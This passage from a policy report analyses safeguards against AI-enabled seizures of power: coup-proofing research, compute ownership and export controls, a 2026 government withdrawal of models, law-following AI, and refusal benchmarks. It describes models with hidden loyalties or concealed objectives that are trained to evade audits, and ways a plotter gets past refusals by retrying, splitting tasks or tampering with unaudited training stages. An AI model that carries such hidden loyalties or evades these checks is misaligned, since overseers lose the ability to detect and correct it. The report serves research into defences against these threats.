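It is less certain that new forces provoke attempts. A ruler who already expects a coup has more reason to set up a new force, and De Bruin acknowledges that the data can't rule out this explanation. New militias and intelligence services were followed by more coup attempts, while new presidential guards and militarised police had no statistically significant effect. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), which used a worldwide sample from 1961 to 2000, found that counterbalancing deters coups. De Bruin and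 Powell disagree about whether these forces discourage soldiers from attempting coups, but neither found them useless.

### Rivals who become rebels

A ruler can also try to prevent a coup by removing potential plotters from the government and the army. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, argues that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa exclude rival ethnic groups, even at the risk of civil war, because people who share control of a state's armed forces can't credibly promise not to use them against one another. Each prepares for betrayal by building a network of loyal officers, which makes the others more afraid. According to a Peace Research Institute Oslo note on Roessler's later book, excluding rivals makes a coup less likely but a civil war more likely. New rulers often end up fighting rebellions led by their former comrades-in-arms.

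Those comrades are the closest example in this literature of plotters changing routes. They once held positions in the state from which they could stage a coup, lost them, and turned to rebellion. Switching was extremely difficult, since rebels have to raise an army and fight towards the capital. They did it anyway, presumably because they had lost their share of power and had followers who would fight.

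The exchange can make sense for the ruler, since a distant rebellion is less immediately dangerous than a disloyal officer in the palace. It may be terrible for everybody else, because a coup can be over in a day while a civil war can last for years. So *h2* may again be much larger than *h1*.

Powell (2014), in *Trading Coups for Civil War*, presents evidence that efforts to prevent coups generally increase the risk of civil war. But some of that increase may come from rebels who never had a chance of staging a coup, rather than from blocked plotters. A ruler who weakens the army to prevent a coup also makes it worse at fighting, which encourages these rebels. The effect on the country could be the same, but the remedy in this case would be a way to restrain officers without weakening the army.

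A ruler who accepts a higher risk of civil war to avoid a coup may not be safe from coups for long. Sudduth (2020), in *Leader Culpability and Coups during Civil War*, cites research in which coup attempts were about 82% more likely during a civil war than in peacetime. Nearly a quarter of all attempts since 1950 took place during a civil war. However, countries prone to civil war may be prone to coups for other reasons.

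### Did open coups turn into something quieter?

Democratic backsliding looks most like an AI-enabled power grab by a head of state, but it is also the hardest case to interpret. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) compares how democracies have broken down since the Cold War. Military coups became much rarer, and so did executive coups, in which elected leaders suspend the constitution in one stroke. Five democracies had an executive coup in the 1990s, including Peru and Belarus, but only Niger did between 2000 and 2013. Over the same period, more leaders removed checks on their power one at a time by legal means, as happened in Venezuela. Bermeo calls this executive aggrandisement.

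Turkey is one of Bermeo's main examples. After winning a large majority in 2002, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's party passed laws that made it easier to prosecute journalists. A referendum in 2010 allowed the president to name 14 of the 17 judges on the Constitutional Court. In 2014 the government gave the justice minister more power over the judiciary, and within six months more than 3,000 judges lost their posts. Voters or elected officials backed each change, so opponents found it hard to point to a moment when democracy ended.

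Bermeo calls such methods "rational responses" to incentives, and argues that aid sanctions against governments that take power illegally have reduced the number of coups. But a general whom sanctions deter from a military coup can't switch to executive aggrandisement like Erdoğan's, because only someone who already holds elected office can do that. The only trends that could reflect the same kind of actor switching methods are the fall in executive coups and the rise in aggrandisement. Executive coups fell from five to one, too small a change to establish much.

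Other explanations fit the same trends. Waldner and Lust (2018) note in *Unwelcome Change* that countries can now become democracies at lower incomes than before, and that scholars have long described many newer democracies as missing some crucial element. If more elected leaders faced only weak courts, aggrandisement would increase even if no leader had ever considered a coup. Bermeo also points out that Ecuador's last three elected presidents before Rafael Correa all lost office early under pressure from the media, protesters, legislators and judges. Correa then weakened several of those institutions, which looks more like self-defence than a substitute for a coup.

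Bermeo's finding about promissory coups, in which soldiers overthrow a government and promise to hold elections soon, has a similar problem. Their share of successful coups rose from 35% before 1990 to 85% afterwards. Plotters may have learned to make promises to avoid sanctions, but the share could also have risen because open-ended coups became rarer. Suppose one decade had 20 successful coups, 7 promissory and 13 open-ended. If the next decade had 7 promissory coups and only 1 open-ended coup, the promissory share would rise to 88% without any plotter changing method.

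Researchers disagree in the same way about elections. Some of the work that Bermeo reviews concludes that international monitors pushed politicians from stuffing ballots on election day to manipulating the election months earlier, such as by keeping opponents off the ballot. Judith Kelley, who studied the effects of monitoring, rejects this but agrees that much of the cheating now happens before election day. The experiments in Ghana make it credible that cheating shifts from one place to another, but they don't settle whether it also shifted to before election day.

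If elected leaders did switch, the new method may have been less harmful. Bermeo finds that dictatorships that replace democracies have become shorter and less authoritarian on average, and argues that gradual changes are easier to reverse because some institutions survive. But after the opposition won Venezuela's 2015 legislative election, one of Bermeo's hopeful examples, institutions loyal to the president took away most of the new legislature's power. Open coups also haven't disappeared. De Bruin told Duck of Minerva, a political science blog, that Mali, Niger, Guinea, Chad, Sudan and Myanmar had seen coup attempts in 2021.

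De Bruin also described research on coups and research on backsliding as largely separate. A study that joined them could follow leaders who planned or tried an executive coup and failed, and record what they did next and whether it worked. Comparing these leaders with similar ones who never met an obstacle would help show whether the failure caused them to switch methods or they would have done so anyway.

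### Four features that predict switching

The cases differ in how determined the blocked people were, how close the best substitute was, how hard it was to switch, and whether they could see the block. The ratings in the table are judgements.

| Case | Determination | Closest substitute | Cost of switching | Visibility of the block | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crime | Often low | A similar target nearby | Usually low | Partial | Displacement in about a quarter of checks, and usually smaller than the gain |
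| Hijackers | High | Other hostage attacks | Moderate | High | Kidnappings and assassinations rose |
| Party workers in Ghana | High | The same trick a few kilometres away | A short drive, if the party is organised | Partial | Much of the misconduct moved |
| Soldiers facing a rival force | High | None as good | Very high | High | They used the same route and failed more often |
| Excluded ethnic rivals | High | Rebellion | Very high | High | The risk of civil war rose |
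| Elected leaders | High | Legal removal of checks | Years of work and a political majority | High | The trends fit switching but don't prove it |

Determination seems to matter most in whether people switch. Burglars usually have plenty of other houses within walking distance, yet burglary prevention often displaces little crime. Excluded ethnic rivals had only an expensive and dangerous substitute, and some of them still used it. But determined people also tend to belong to organisations with money and followers, so we can't use these six cases to separate the effect of wanting power from that of having the means to pursue it.

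Whether people have a close substitute helps to explain what determined people do when a route is blocked. Ghanaian party workers had a nearly identical alternative and used it within days. Soldiers had no such alternative, so they tried the blocked route again. Both responses are bad for the defender, but the soldiers had a lower chance of success.

How hard it is to switch depends on who is switching as well as on how far apart the two routes are. In Ghana's 2012 election, moving fraud to another polling station was feasible for a party with a strong local network and much harder for one without. This matters for AI because a strong local network provides, among other things, people who can coordinate quickly and keep quiet.

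The effect of visibility is less obvious. Near Yuma, infiltrators could avoid the measures they saw but not the hidden ones. When people know that a safeguard exists but not how far it extends, they may avoid more than it covers. This could explain the fall in burglaries across Kirkholt and the lower registration across whole constituencies in Ghana. An AI company could aim for the same effect by announcing that auditors will inspect some of its models each year without saying which. The effect would probably fade if the auditors always skipped the same models.

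### Which cases resemble a head of state or a company chief

An elected head of state most resembles the leaders Bermeo describes. Such a leader is usually ambitious and well organised, can see most legal safeguards in advance, and already controls ministries that could be used to try a slower route. Three of the four features therefore point towards displacement. The exception is the difficulty of switching, which a leader with several years left in office may be able to overcome. If the law prevents a president from taking personal command of automated forces, defenders should expect pressure on the courts and the civil service next. This prediction rests mainly on the four features, because the direct evidence that elected leaders have switched is weak.

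It is harder to say which of these cases a company chief resembles. For methods inside the company, the best comparison is a Ghanaian party in one of its strongholds, with loyal staff, good information about the observers and a nearly identical alternative close by. If auditors examine only the last stage of training, a determined chief can tamper with an earlier one. The experiments suggest that such partial audits lose much of their value, and that auditors should check neighbouring stages before concluding that an audit has worked.

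The closest precedent for a complete change of route is the excluded insider who becomes a rebel. A chief who gives up on secret loyalties and tries to build an army or win political office would have to sacrifice a lot, much as the rebels did. But the rebels had already lost their place in government, whereas a chief who fails to corrupt a model may still have a fortune and a company to protect. That is a reason to expect fewer chiefs to switch, but a weaker one if the safeguard itself takes away what the chief has, for example if the government seizes the company over a suspected plot. Officials who do this may need to leave the chief an acceptable way out, or prepare for a more desperate attempt.

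If most company chiefs are opportunists, ordinary crime may be a better guide than any of the political cases. A chief who uses an unrestricted model only because nobody has blocked access to it resembles a thief who tries car doors, looking for one that is unlocked. But nobody can tell in advance whether a company's chief is an opportunist.

These comparisons also fail in two important ways. The studies of crime, terrorism and elections count many events, so a few very persistent people hardly change the average. Those averages are less reassuring for AI, because only a few people may ever be in a position to seize power with it, and one persistent person could decide the outcome. The other difference favours the defender. Party workers and burglars can try again next week, but a chief whom investigators catch planting a secret loyalty may not get a second chance.

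Switching may also be more common with AI than it was historically. Parties in Ghana needed trusted people in each district, and rebels needed thousands of fighters, but AI systems could do the work of both groups.

De Bruin's findings may apply especially poorly to AI-enabled power grabs. Rival forces made coups fail mainly because some of their members resisted, partly out of fear that a new ruler would demote or disband them. That motive doesn't apply to autonomous weapons. A government could try to counterbalance by dividing its automated forces among several commands, but this might not produce the same resistance unless people in each command could still refuse to take part.

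## Are compute and model access needed on every route, and who controls them?

A safeguard on compute or model access covers several routes only if would-be rulers need more than an ordinary customer can get, and if someone else can withhold it from them. In the earlier table of routes, both are essential for economic dominance and model access is essential for insider control, but executive misuse is possible without either. Whether anyone can withhold them depends largely on who owns the chips and how soon outsiders catch up.

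### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Stead and Hobbs give three figures to show how few companies supply AI compute. Nvidia received 83% of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of AI compute. They are right that the supply is concentrated, but the last figure is probably too high and the other two are easy to misread.

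Nvidia's 83% is a share of spending, which can differ from its share of computing power because some chips cost more than others for the same work. Google, for example, holds about 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, according to *Who owns the world's compute?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Around three quarters of that is on chips Google designed, so Google's designs provide nearly a fifth of the total. Their share may be growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Broadcom, which supplies these chips, had doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter, to the equivalent of 2 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips.

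TSMC's 90% share covers all advanced chips, including those in phones. Dependence on TSMC is still more serious than dependence on Nvidia, because TSMC makes the AI chips for Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. A buyer who switches from Nvidia to one of the others still relies on TSMC's factories.

The claim about three companies doesn't fit Epoch AI's estimates, where five companies are needed to reach a similar share. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that Google and Meta together own around a third, which puts Meta at roughly 8%. That leaves about 63% for the other four, so Amazon, Microsoft and Google own less than that without Oracle. The two-thirds figure may describe cloud computing in general, where those three are the largest companies.

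The companies that own the chips often don't build the best models. The table combines estimates of chip use from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) with ownership information from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
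| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

By the autumn of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of roughly 16 million H100s. Even OpenAI was using only about 11% of that, and no developer was close to having most of the world's compute.

Renting chips also gives somebody outside the company a way to intervene. If the chief executive of OpenAI or Anthropic tried to use the company's AI to seize power, the cloud companies that own the chips could switch them off if they noticed. Google and SpaceX mostly supply their own computing power, so a safeguard that worked through cloud companies would restrain their leaders much less.

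### How far behind outsiders are

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own chips. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that the developer can't take the model back or see what people do with it. Restrictions on the best closed models therefore work only until an open-weight model matches them.

Estimates of this delay vary with the test. On its general index of capability, Epoch AI found that the gap averaged four months from January to May 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an October 2025 estimate of around three months. The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute measured a cybersecurity gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind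 the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

All of these comparisons count from the date a company releases its model. Insiders use new models for months before that, so an outsider with the best open-weight model is further behind the head of the company than behind its customers.

How much a few months matter depends on the pace of progress. Suppose the useful work that AI can do on a given chip doubles every *d* months. Somebody whose models are *g* months ahead then gets more out of each chip than everybody else, by a factor of

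advantage = 2^(g/d)

A four-month lead gives an advantage of a factor of 1.26 if doubling takes a year, 2 if it takes four months, and 16 if it takes one month. These doubling times are invented, but they show why the same lead could be a minor inconvenience now and decisive during rapid self-improvement. The formula also measures only the quantity of AI work. If only the newest model can find a particular flaw in an army's software, any number of copies of an older model may be useless.

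Some routes don't require a lead in AI. A president who wants AI to read citizens' messages could use an open-weight model, which has no supplier who could object. A plotter who wants to hack military systems usually does need a lead, because the defenders can use the newest models too. But defenders can be slow to update their software. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. An older model was good enough because the developers had already published the fixes.

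Limits on model access are therefore weak against executive misuse and stronger against plans that depend on outdoing capable defenders. Open-weight models also help here, because they reduce the advantage of anyone who keeps the best model private.

### Chips that cross borders anyway

A downloaded model still needs chips to run on, and nobody can copy chips for free. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, so China is the best test of whether limits on compute hold.

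Export controls on AI chips are only partly effective. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, but slightly more than SpaceXAI was using at the end of that year. Trade records are consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

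C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, studied six months of government records and concluded that its count of diverted Nvidia chips was almost certainly too low. It also highlighted Megaspeed International, which imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025. Megaspeed is reportedly the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, and its network of owners may have ties to China.

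Legal ways around the export limits may give China more computing power than smuggling does. Chinese companies can generally rent chips in foreign data centres, which Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out. In January 2026 the US government began to consider licences for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the US think tank IFP, estimated that the new rule could permit exports of up to a million chips. An H200 does about as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them would exceed the central estimate for everything smuggled through 2025.

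Even so, China has found it hard to match the largest American sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. Limits that are partly evaded can still keep a country from having more compute than everybody else combined, which matters for economic dominance. They do little to stop a government from watching its own population, because that takes much less compute.

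### Measures aimed at people who already have access

Export controls and restricted model releases limit outsiders' access, but some of the people most likely to attempt a power grab already have the chips and models. A safeguard against them has to let other people see what they are doing, or ensure that others have comparable resources.

Companies could report how they use their compute. An auditor would compare the total with the amounts used for training, research, customers and internal work, and look for any that is unaccounted for. The comparison would have to be accurate enough to catch small diversions. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million two years later. Somebody who secretly diverted 6% of the later total would have as much compute as the whole company had at the end of 2023. Outsiders could not detect this from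 public information, because the plausible range for the later total is 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

If a developer rents its compute, an auditor could check the developer's records against the cloud provider's bills. The auditor would have fewer independent records to compare for Google and SpaceX. Compute reports would also miss a small change that gave a model a secret loyalty, so they are more useful for finding a hidden AI workforce.

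Other checks track the model itself. Longview Philanthropy suggests hashing model weights and comparing the hashes with an independent registry. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. An auditor could examine a model, register its hash and later confirm that a ministry was running that exact model. This would reveal whether the model had been replaced, but it wouldn't reveal a loyalty that the auditor had missed. Longview warns that a state could misuse tools like these to control how companies train their models.

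Legislatures could watch how the executive uses AI. Longview proposes treating the government's conversations with AI systems, and the logs of what those systems do, as official records that agencies must keep. Judges would control who could read them. A committee could not read millions of logs by hand, so it would need capable AI and the compute to run it. The records would help most against a president who gives orders through official systems and least against one who runs an open-weight model on private chips.

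Having several suppliers is harder for one person to undo than an audit arrangement, because a chief executive can stop cooperating with auditors but can't close a competitor. However, the suppliers are less independent than they appear. Google makes its own models, owns chips that Anthropic uses, and rents more chips from SpaceX, which also rents chips to Anthropic. A failure or a hostile decision at one of these companies could affect several developers.

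Spreading compute across democracies would prevent any single government from controlling all of it. Longview also wants democracies as a group to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals. But the location of a data centre may matter less than who owns it, and American companies often build theirs abroad. If a European government rented such a site to run an American model, an order from Washington might still cut off the model or the chips. To be independent, the government would need chips under its own law and a model that nobody could withdraw, and an open-weight model would be enough even if it was a few months old.

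### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department issued such an order, telling Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

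In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains how officials could act so quickly. US export rules cover technology as well as goods, and the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by sending a company a letter, without consulting the public. It had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China, but never before to control access to an AI model. Rozenshtein found the legal basis plausible, though it was far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export.

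The facts were also disputed. Someone, reportedly at Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to get past Fable's safeguards. The former White House AI adviser David Sacks described a serious risk of cyber weapons and said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could find. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

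Amazon was an investor in Anthropic and supplied much of its compute. If the reports were right, Amazon prompted the government to act against Anthropic. A supplier might check a dangerous developer this way, but the case also shows how much influence a supplier can have.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then allowed a list of "trusted partners" to resume using Mythos 5 before others, Tech Policy Press reported. When the department lifted the remaining controls, Lutnick wrote that it had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Bove 2026, *Fortune*). Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan 2026).

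The government influenced more than one supplier even though they were competing. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to a government request to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at first. It released the model more widely after the government approved in July. An executive order issued on 2 June had stated explicitly that it did not require companies to get a licence.

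None of this was a power grab, and the government may have had good reasons to act. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, accepts that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate but is more worried about what a president could do with the same authority. For example, a president could secretly let the Republican National Committee use the latest models before an election while denying them to the Democrats, or hold back a company's model to help a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

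Hadshar worries about risk moving from companies to the government. This could happen because a control point that can stop a dangerous company can also deny AI to the president's opponents and give officials a head start. The June framework calls for developers to offer new models to the government up to 30 days before their partners get them. If the value of AI work doubled every month, a full 30-day lead would double what officials could get from each chip.

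But a government that can withhold a model can't necessarily command it. The June order gave no official a system that would falsify an election count or attack protesters. The power to withhold models would be far more useful to a would-be ruler if the government could also make a model's obedience a secret condition of release. In the earlier example, government oversight that halved the risk from a company chief was worthwhile unless it raised the head of state's chance of success from 35% to about 55%. Secret conditions seem much more likely to raise it that much than a public and temporary ban.

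Just Security, a US law and policy forum, argued that the administration could not lawfully create a licensing system without a plausible basis in statute, and that courts would immediately block any attempt. Courts may offer less protection than this suggests, since Anthropic obeyed the same day and OpenAI changed its launch without a formal order.

Critics of the June order still think some such power should exist. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily if the government had to disclose the decision and courts could review it. It would also consider letting Congress overturn the decision. These conditions would leave the control point in place but make it harder for one person to misuse. As of October the government had not published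 its framework, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered.

### Economic dominance by legal means

Limits on compute or exclusive access matter more for blocking economic dominance than for blocking any other route, because economic dominance may involve no crime that a court or a law-abiding AI system could prevent.

To have most of the world's compute, a company would have to get most of the new supply. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grows at that rate, every 100 units of compute today will become 250 in a year. A company with 25 of the first 100, roughly Google's share, would need 125 of the 250 to hold half, so it would have to obtain 100 of the 150 new units, or two thirds.

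If a rule limited every company to 30% of new chips, the same company would end the year with 70 of the 250, or 28%, and its share could never pass 30%. The rule would have to count chips a company rents or designs for itself as well as those it buys, and apply in every country that sells chips. TSMC's factories would be an obvious place to enforce it, but enforcing it there would give whoever had authority over the factories another control point.

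Limiting compute is less effective if one company also has much better models. If *x* is a company's share of compute and *m* is its advantage per chip from the earlier formula, its share of all AI work is

share of AI work = x × m / (x × m + 1 − x)

The table assumes that the company's models are four months ahead of everybody else's.

| Share of compute | Work per chip doubles every year | Every four months | Every month |
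|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 18% | 64% |
| 25% | 30% | 40% | 84% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 96% |

Reducing the company's share of compute from 60% to 25% lowers its share of AI work from 65% to 30% when progress is slow, but only from 96% to 84% when the work per chip doubles every month. In the fast case, a rule that cut the company's lead from four months to one would do much more, lowering its share of AI work from 84% to 40% if it had 25% of compute. Such a rule might require the company to let competitors use its best models within a month of using them itself. This would leave less time for safety tests and give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

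Access rules would not remove a company's advantage in compute. If everybody had equally good models, a company with 60% of the chips would still do 60% of the AI work. Better models would no longer widen its lead, but the lead would already be enormous. The earlier fault tree rests on the assumption that blocking either compute or model access would close this route. Blocking either one may stop a company from outgrowing the rest of the world, but a company could become dangerously powerful well before that point.

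Customers could also limit the company's power by going elsewhere. As long as open-weight models are only a few months behind, customers can refuse to pay much more than that lead is worth. Stead and Hobbs describe how this check could fail. A developer might offer its systems to everybody and still capture almost all of the economic benefit because of how the market works. Once governments and industries depended on those systems, the developer could dictate terms to them. Anthropic's customers lost access to two models within hours in June, and a dominant company could threaten to cut off a government that tried to regulate it just as quickly. The threat would be much weaker against a government that had kept its own chips and regularly tested an open-weight replacement.

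## Can AI systems that refuse unlawful orders close several routes at once?

Insider control of models, misuse of executive office and military automation all depend on AI systems obeying orders. In the earlier fault tree, removing that obedience halved the risk from a person with all four routes, from 4.0% to 2.0%. In theory, that makes refusal the most promising single safeguard. Societies already rely on people to refuse unlawful orders, such as soldiers told to fire on a crowd or election officials told to change a count. A company could train AI systems to refuse the same orders.

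Copies of one AI model will usually respond alike to the same order, whereas people vary in whether they refuse. If a president needs 100 officers for an unlawful operation and only one officer in ten would agree, an army with 1,000 officers has enough. With a thousand copies of one model, the president can't pick out a willing tenth. If the model refuses, none of the copies will help, unless somebody finds a wording that gets past the refusal, which would give the president the whole workforce.

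### Law-following AI

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies should design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws, especially in high-stakes settings such as government. The paper uses "AI agent" to mean a system that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer. A law-following agent would work loyally for its principal, the person or organisation that gives it orders, but would refuse to break the law for them.

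O'Keefe and colleagues begin their legal argument with human agents. A bookkeeper who commits fraud on a manager's orders has still committed fraud. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains their point that the law on acting for others developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law. This keeps principals from profiting by handing the illegal part of a job to someone else. An AI agent without that duty would offer its principal a kind of help that no employee could lawfully give.

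In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) apply this to the state. They want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving those agents any government power. Checking afterwards would be harder, because an agency that already depends on a system has a reason to overlook its faults.

A law-following AI system doesn't have to recognise a power grab to refuse to help with one. If a president orders it to delete valid votes, it only has to recognise that deleting them is a crime. This is an advantage because a plotter will rarely describe the whole plan. But the plotter could split the plan into parts that look harmless. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) also notes that many laws depend on what a person intended, which is difficult to apply to AI systems. If one AI agent writes part of a hacking tool,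 another writes the rest and a third runs it, perhaps none of them has the intention that makes hacking a crime.

### What company rules cover

Anthropic goes further than the law. *Claude's Constitution*, a January 2026 document that helps shape its Claude models, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It says Claude should likewise refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, calls this encouragement of conscientious objection the most striking part of the document.

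Anthropic asks Claude to judge legitimacy by considering whether a person is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold that person to account, and whether the person is acting openly. It also wants Claude to support checks and balances even where no law requires them. A rule this broad could cover a secret loyalty that breaks no law, but applying it requires political judgements on which reasonable people disagree.

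OpenAI's published rules are less direct about power. The *Model Spec* (2025) rules out using OpenAI's models for mass surveillance or to erode participation in civic life. The company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that a few people should not control AI or take most of its benefits. That statement is mainly about who should have access to AI, and it gives a model little guidance on which orders to refuse.

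Both companies' rules are clearest for the models that ordinary customers use. Shany says in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* that Anthropic wrote its constitution for "mainline, general-purpose models". Its government customers have had specialised ones. OpenAI's document covers the models behind its products, which would leave out a model that only its own staff use. Neither company's rules are a firm promise about the internal model that a company chief would want for a power grab, or the government model that a president would want.

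The constitution also leaves it extremely unclear, according to *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, how Claude should behave if the people at the top of its chain of command are illegitimate. A model might refuse to help people take control of a company and then, once they had control, treat their orders as coming from the company.

### How often models refuse

Written rules are weak evidence of how models behave, and very few published tests cover seizures of power. Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *PowerBench*, knew of no earlier evaluation of how models respond when a user asks for help gaining power or reducing someone else's. They wrote three kinds of request, with 192 of each, and 192 control requests that shift nobody's power but that models still tend to refuse. They sent every request to 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones.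 Each request ends by asking for help with a goal but names no method, so the method cannot be the reason a model refuses.

| Request | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| The user gains power and nobody loses it | 3.1% |
| Somebody else loses power and the user doesn't gain it | 14.5% |
| The user takes power from somebody else | 23.6% |
| The user takes power from an individual | 13.8% |
| The user takes power from a whole society | 41.3% |
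| Control requests | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused to help take power more often than they refused to help someone merely gain or remove it. Refusals also rose steeply with the number of people who would lose power, which did not happen with the control requests. So the models seem to respond to the danger itself. But they still gave some help with more than half of the requests to take power from a society. Some of that help may have been harmless, since people often take power from one another legitimately, for instance by winning an election.

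A plotter free to use any of the 24 models could pick the one that refuses least, so the average refusal rates matter less than they seem to. Across the three kinds of power request, refusal rates ranged from 35.1% for the strictest model to 1.0% for the most permissive. The same problem arises with routes, where the plotter's best remaining route determines the risk.

A plotter can also ask again after a refusal. Suppose a plan has ten steps and a model refuses each request 41% of the time. With one try at each step, the chance of getting help with all ten is 0.59^10, or about 0.5%. With three tries at each step, the chance rises to nearly half. These figures assume each refusal is independent, which favors the plotter, because a model that refuses once will probably refuse again. Even so, a company should look into repeated refusals instead of counting each one as a success, because a plotter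 who keeps asking may eventually get help.

*PowerBench* also found that models were hardly more cautious with users who already had a lot of power. Martorell and colleagues could not detect an effect of the user's existing power within any single kind of request, and found only a modest one when they pooled all three kinds. This is discouraging, because heads of state and company chiefs are the people most likely to attempt a power grab. But the odds of refusal roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. A plotter who sent AI agents to get help from other companies' models would therefore be refused more often, unless the agents passed themselves off as people.

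The test may overstate or understate how often models would refuse unlawful orders. Each model received a single message with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, and many models behave differently when they can reason first. None of them had to carry out an order. A model that gives advice about winning control of a ministry might still refuse to delete the ministry's records, and one that declines to give advice might delete them if the instruction looked like routine maintenance.

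Related tests give mixed results. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models using more than 2,100 real operations in which authoritarian states tried to influence public opinion abroad. Most models would help at least some of the time. Some made the propaganda worse by inventing details, while others complied but toned it down. *AuAu* (2026) reports that 17 models agreed with many authoritarian statements in questionnaires but produced far fewer authoritarian responses in realistic tasks, so a model's stated opinions are a poor predictor of what it will do. Models from authoritarian countries did no worse than the others, so a buyer can't assume that a model from a democracy is safe.

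A model that does well on all these tests can still fail to refuse. Users can disguise what they want, and the company's own staff can retrain the model to ignore its rules, as Forethought warns.

### Finding a loyalty that somebody has hidden

An insider might secretly train the model to obey one person's unlawful orders while still refusing everyone else's. The system would then appear law-abiding in ordinary tests.

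Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment on a similar problem in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated graders used in training would reward, even when that made its answers worse, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine its weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and didn't find it.

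Anthropic later gave the same puzzle to AI investigators. A single investigator solved it in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many raised this to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) widened the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalty to a country. The audits' success depended heavily on how the models had learned to hide the behaviour, and models trained more thoroughly not to confess were harder to catch.

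These results are encouraging for auditors with full access, but much less so for anyone else. A customer such as an army usually can't inspect a supplier's training data. The researchers also built the hidden behaviours themselves, and a chief executive with a large budget and months to prepare might hide one better. Still, auditors don't need to succeed every time. If each of three independent audits had a 42% chance of finding a loyalty, the plotter would have only about a 20% chance of passing all three, and might not risk it.

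### Anthropic and the Department of War

In early 2026, Anthropic refused the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself. Their dispute is the best available evidence of what happens when one supplier refuses a government and others are ready to replace it, although it was not a power grab.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the department began using special versions called Claude Gov in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction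 and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

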